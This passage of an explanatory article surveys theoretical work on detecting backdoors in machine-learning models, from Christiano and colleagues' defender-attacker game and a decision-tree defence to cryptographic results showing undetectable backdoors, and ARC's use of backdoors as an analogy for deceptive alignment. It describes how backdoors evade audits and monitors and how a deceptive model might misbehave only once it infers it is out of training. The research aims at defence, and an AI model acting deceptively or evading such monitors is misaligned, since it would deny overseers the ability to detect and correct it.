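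The learning method in the main proof can take exponential time. If F has a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the defender can use that instead, so every class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend.

The defender can also win for some classes of functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues assume that all programs can consult a shared source of random bits, and define a class of functions that look up their answers there. These functions can't be learned efficiently because their answers follow no pattern. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. The researchers conjecture that a similar class exists without the shared source.

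### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, using each bit's value to choose which bit to check next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. The defence counts how many different bits the tree checked on the way to the leaf and raises an alarm if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker may change the answer on fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender raises an alarm if the tree checked 17 or more bits. A leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2¹⁷, or about one in 131,000. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, together they would receive less than 1% of inputs, so the false positive rate is below 1%.

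Suppose f checks j bits of the trigger and f* checks k. At least one in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ of all inputs match the trigger on those bits. These inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, so the functions disagree on all of them. Since the functions must disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion, j + k must be at least 34. The trigger is a random input for f, so j is at most 16 more than 99% of the time. In those cases k is at least 18, and the defender raises an alarm.

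This defence needs no samples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic" because it examines how the function computed its output on the given input. It is a small, provable example of what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do.

The same idea can fail even for slightly more complex functions. Thomas Read found a backdoored Boolean formula (a combination of ANDs and ORs) that differs from a very simple one on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of values at least one time in eight. A detector that looked for rare patterns at individual gates would therefore find nothing unusual about the trigger.

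Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the backdoor. With 20 input bits, the rewritten version has a part that is active on only one random input in 524,288, and the trigger activates it. This suggests that a detector may need to rewrite a computation before looking for anomalies.

### The cryptographic limit

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for general Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two of them behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

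The argument starts with an honest circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. If the attacker flips the output for one input, the outputs still look random. Someone reading the circuit could notice that it treats one input as a special case, but obfuscation hides this. A defender limited to polynomial time therefore does almost no better than guessing at detecting the backdoor. With unlimited time, the defender would nearly always succeed, because the attacker changes only one input out of an exponential number.

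An auditor is in an even weaker position, with no trigger to examine. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can supply a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. This holds for any classifier if the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and for two simple kinds of model even if the auditor has all the parameters and the training data.

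Christiano and colleagues study runtime detection partly because of this result. ARC had already predicted in 2022 that recognising an attack as it happens would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running.

An operator may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the operator picks a random number u and uses the program to calculate

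(x + u) + (y − u)

Each of the three steps fails for about 15% of the possible values of u, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. A majority vote over many values of u then makes errors very rare. The operator never learns whether the program would have got x + y wrong.

The researchers proved that similar methods remove backdoors from models whose task follows a simple enough rule, such as a nearly linear one. In their setting the attacker picks the input but not the task, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker picks the task and the trigger is chosen at random. Averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input is simpler, but an attacker who controls the model can corrupt its answers for all nearby inputs.

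### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that some deep networks can hide backdoors even from an auditor who has all the parameters and unlimited computing time, because the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution. The trainer can use the backdoor to find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Nobody else can find such inputs efficiently.

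The theorem applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Developers of large language models normally train the first layer too, so the theorem doesn't cover those models.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, for networks built with ReLU, a very common activation function, determining whether a network has a trigger patch is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A trigger patch is a fixed pattern of pixels that forces a chosen label on every image, so an auditor would have to search through all possible patches and, for each one, check all possible images. Computer scientists believe that problems complete for this level are harder than NP-complete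 ones, for which an auditor could check a proposed solution quickly.

Prospects for detection are better when the attacker controls only the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure, so the attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The cryptographic backdoors in earlier work avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the parameters or the randomness used in training.

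Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the backdoor depended on an easily learned secret, and both stayed at chance when the secret was designed to be hard to learn. But the defender in these proofs has labelled examples of triggers, and mechanistic anomaly detection has to work without them. Kaneko leaves open how to obtain such examples, and notes that an attacker can make triggers rare or well hidden.

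Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that every learnable classification task favours either the attacker or the defender when one of them has quadratically more computing power. For example, suppose one side can perform about 10¹² operations and its opponents far fewer than 10⁶. Then either a stronger attacker can fool all the weaker defenders with inputs that look natural to them, or a stronger defender can withstand all the weaker attackers.

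This does not always hold for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text. Gluch and colleagues constructed one in which a defender who computes more after seeing the input does better than any defender who must publish a fixed model in advance. The task is artificial and the proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, but the result gives some theoretical support to monitors that send suspicious inputs to a slower check.

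*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment (2025)* also uses cryptographic assumptions to show that filters outside a language model face severe computational barriers, whether they check prompts or answers. The result applies to filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out monitors that read activations.

### Networks produced by ordinary training

An impossibility theorem of this kind means that for any efficient method, someone can construct a network that defeats it. It doesn't imply that the networks people normally train are equally hard to monitor. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit. But it's much more plausible, in ARC's view, that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't explain most of what networks compute.

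The positive theorem doesn't carry over easily either. ARC studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only during training. The honest function stands for a cooperative model, the backdoored function for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. A small ε is realistic here because training would remove any frequent disagreement between the two models.

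But a random trigger isn't realistic. A deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training, and no theorem guarantees that this choice would look random. Learning a new model from scratch might also produce a deceptive one, because a similar process produced the first. ARC concludes that the learning defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive models.

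A mechanistic defence might transfer better because it wouldn't have to learn a replacement model. If a detector could recognise the mechanism by which a model infers that it is no longer in training, it might work regardless of how that mechanism arose. But the decision-tree defence is one of very few mechanistic defences so far.

Developers can also observe the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic proof, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see how the attacker computed f*. Its more recent plan to track structure as it forms during training would use the same kind of information.

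Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for small circuits of logarithmic depth. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, so a defence would have to work without learning them, perhaps by examining the circuit's structure.
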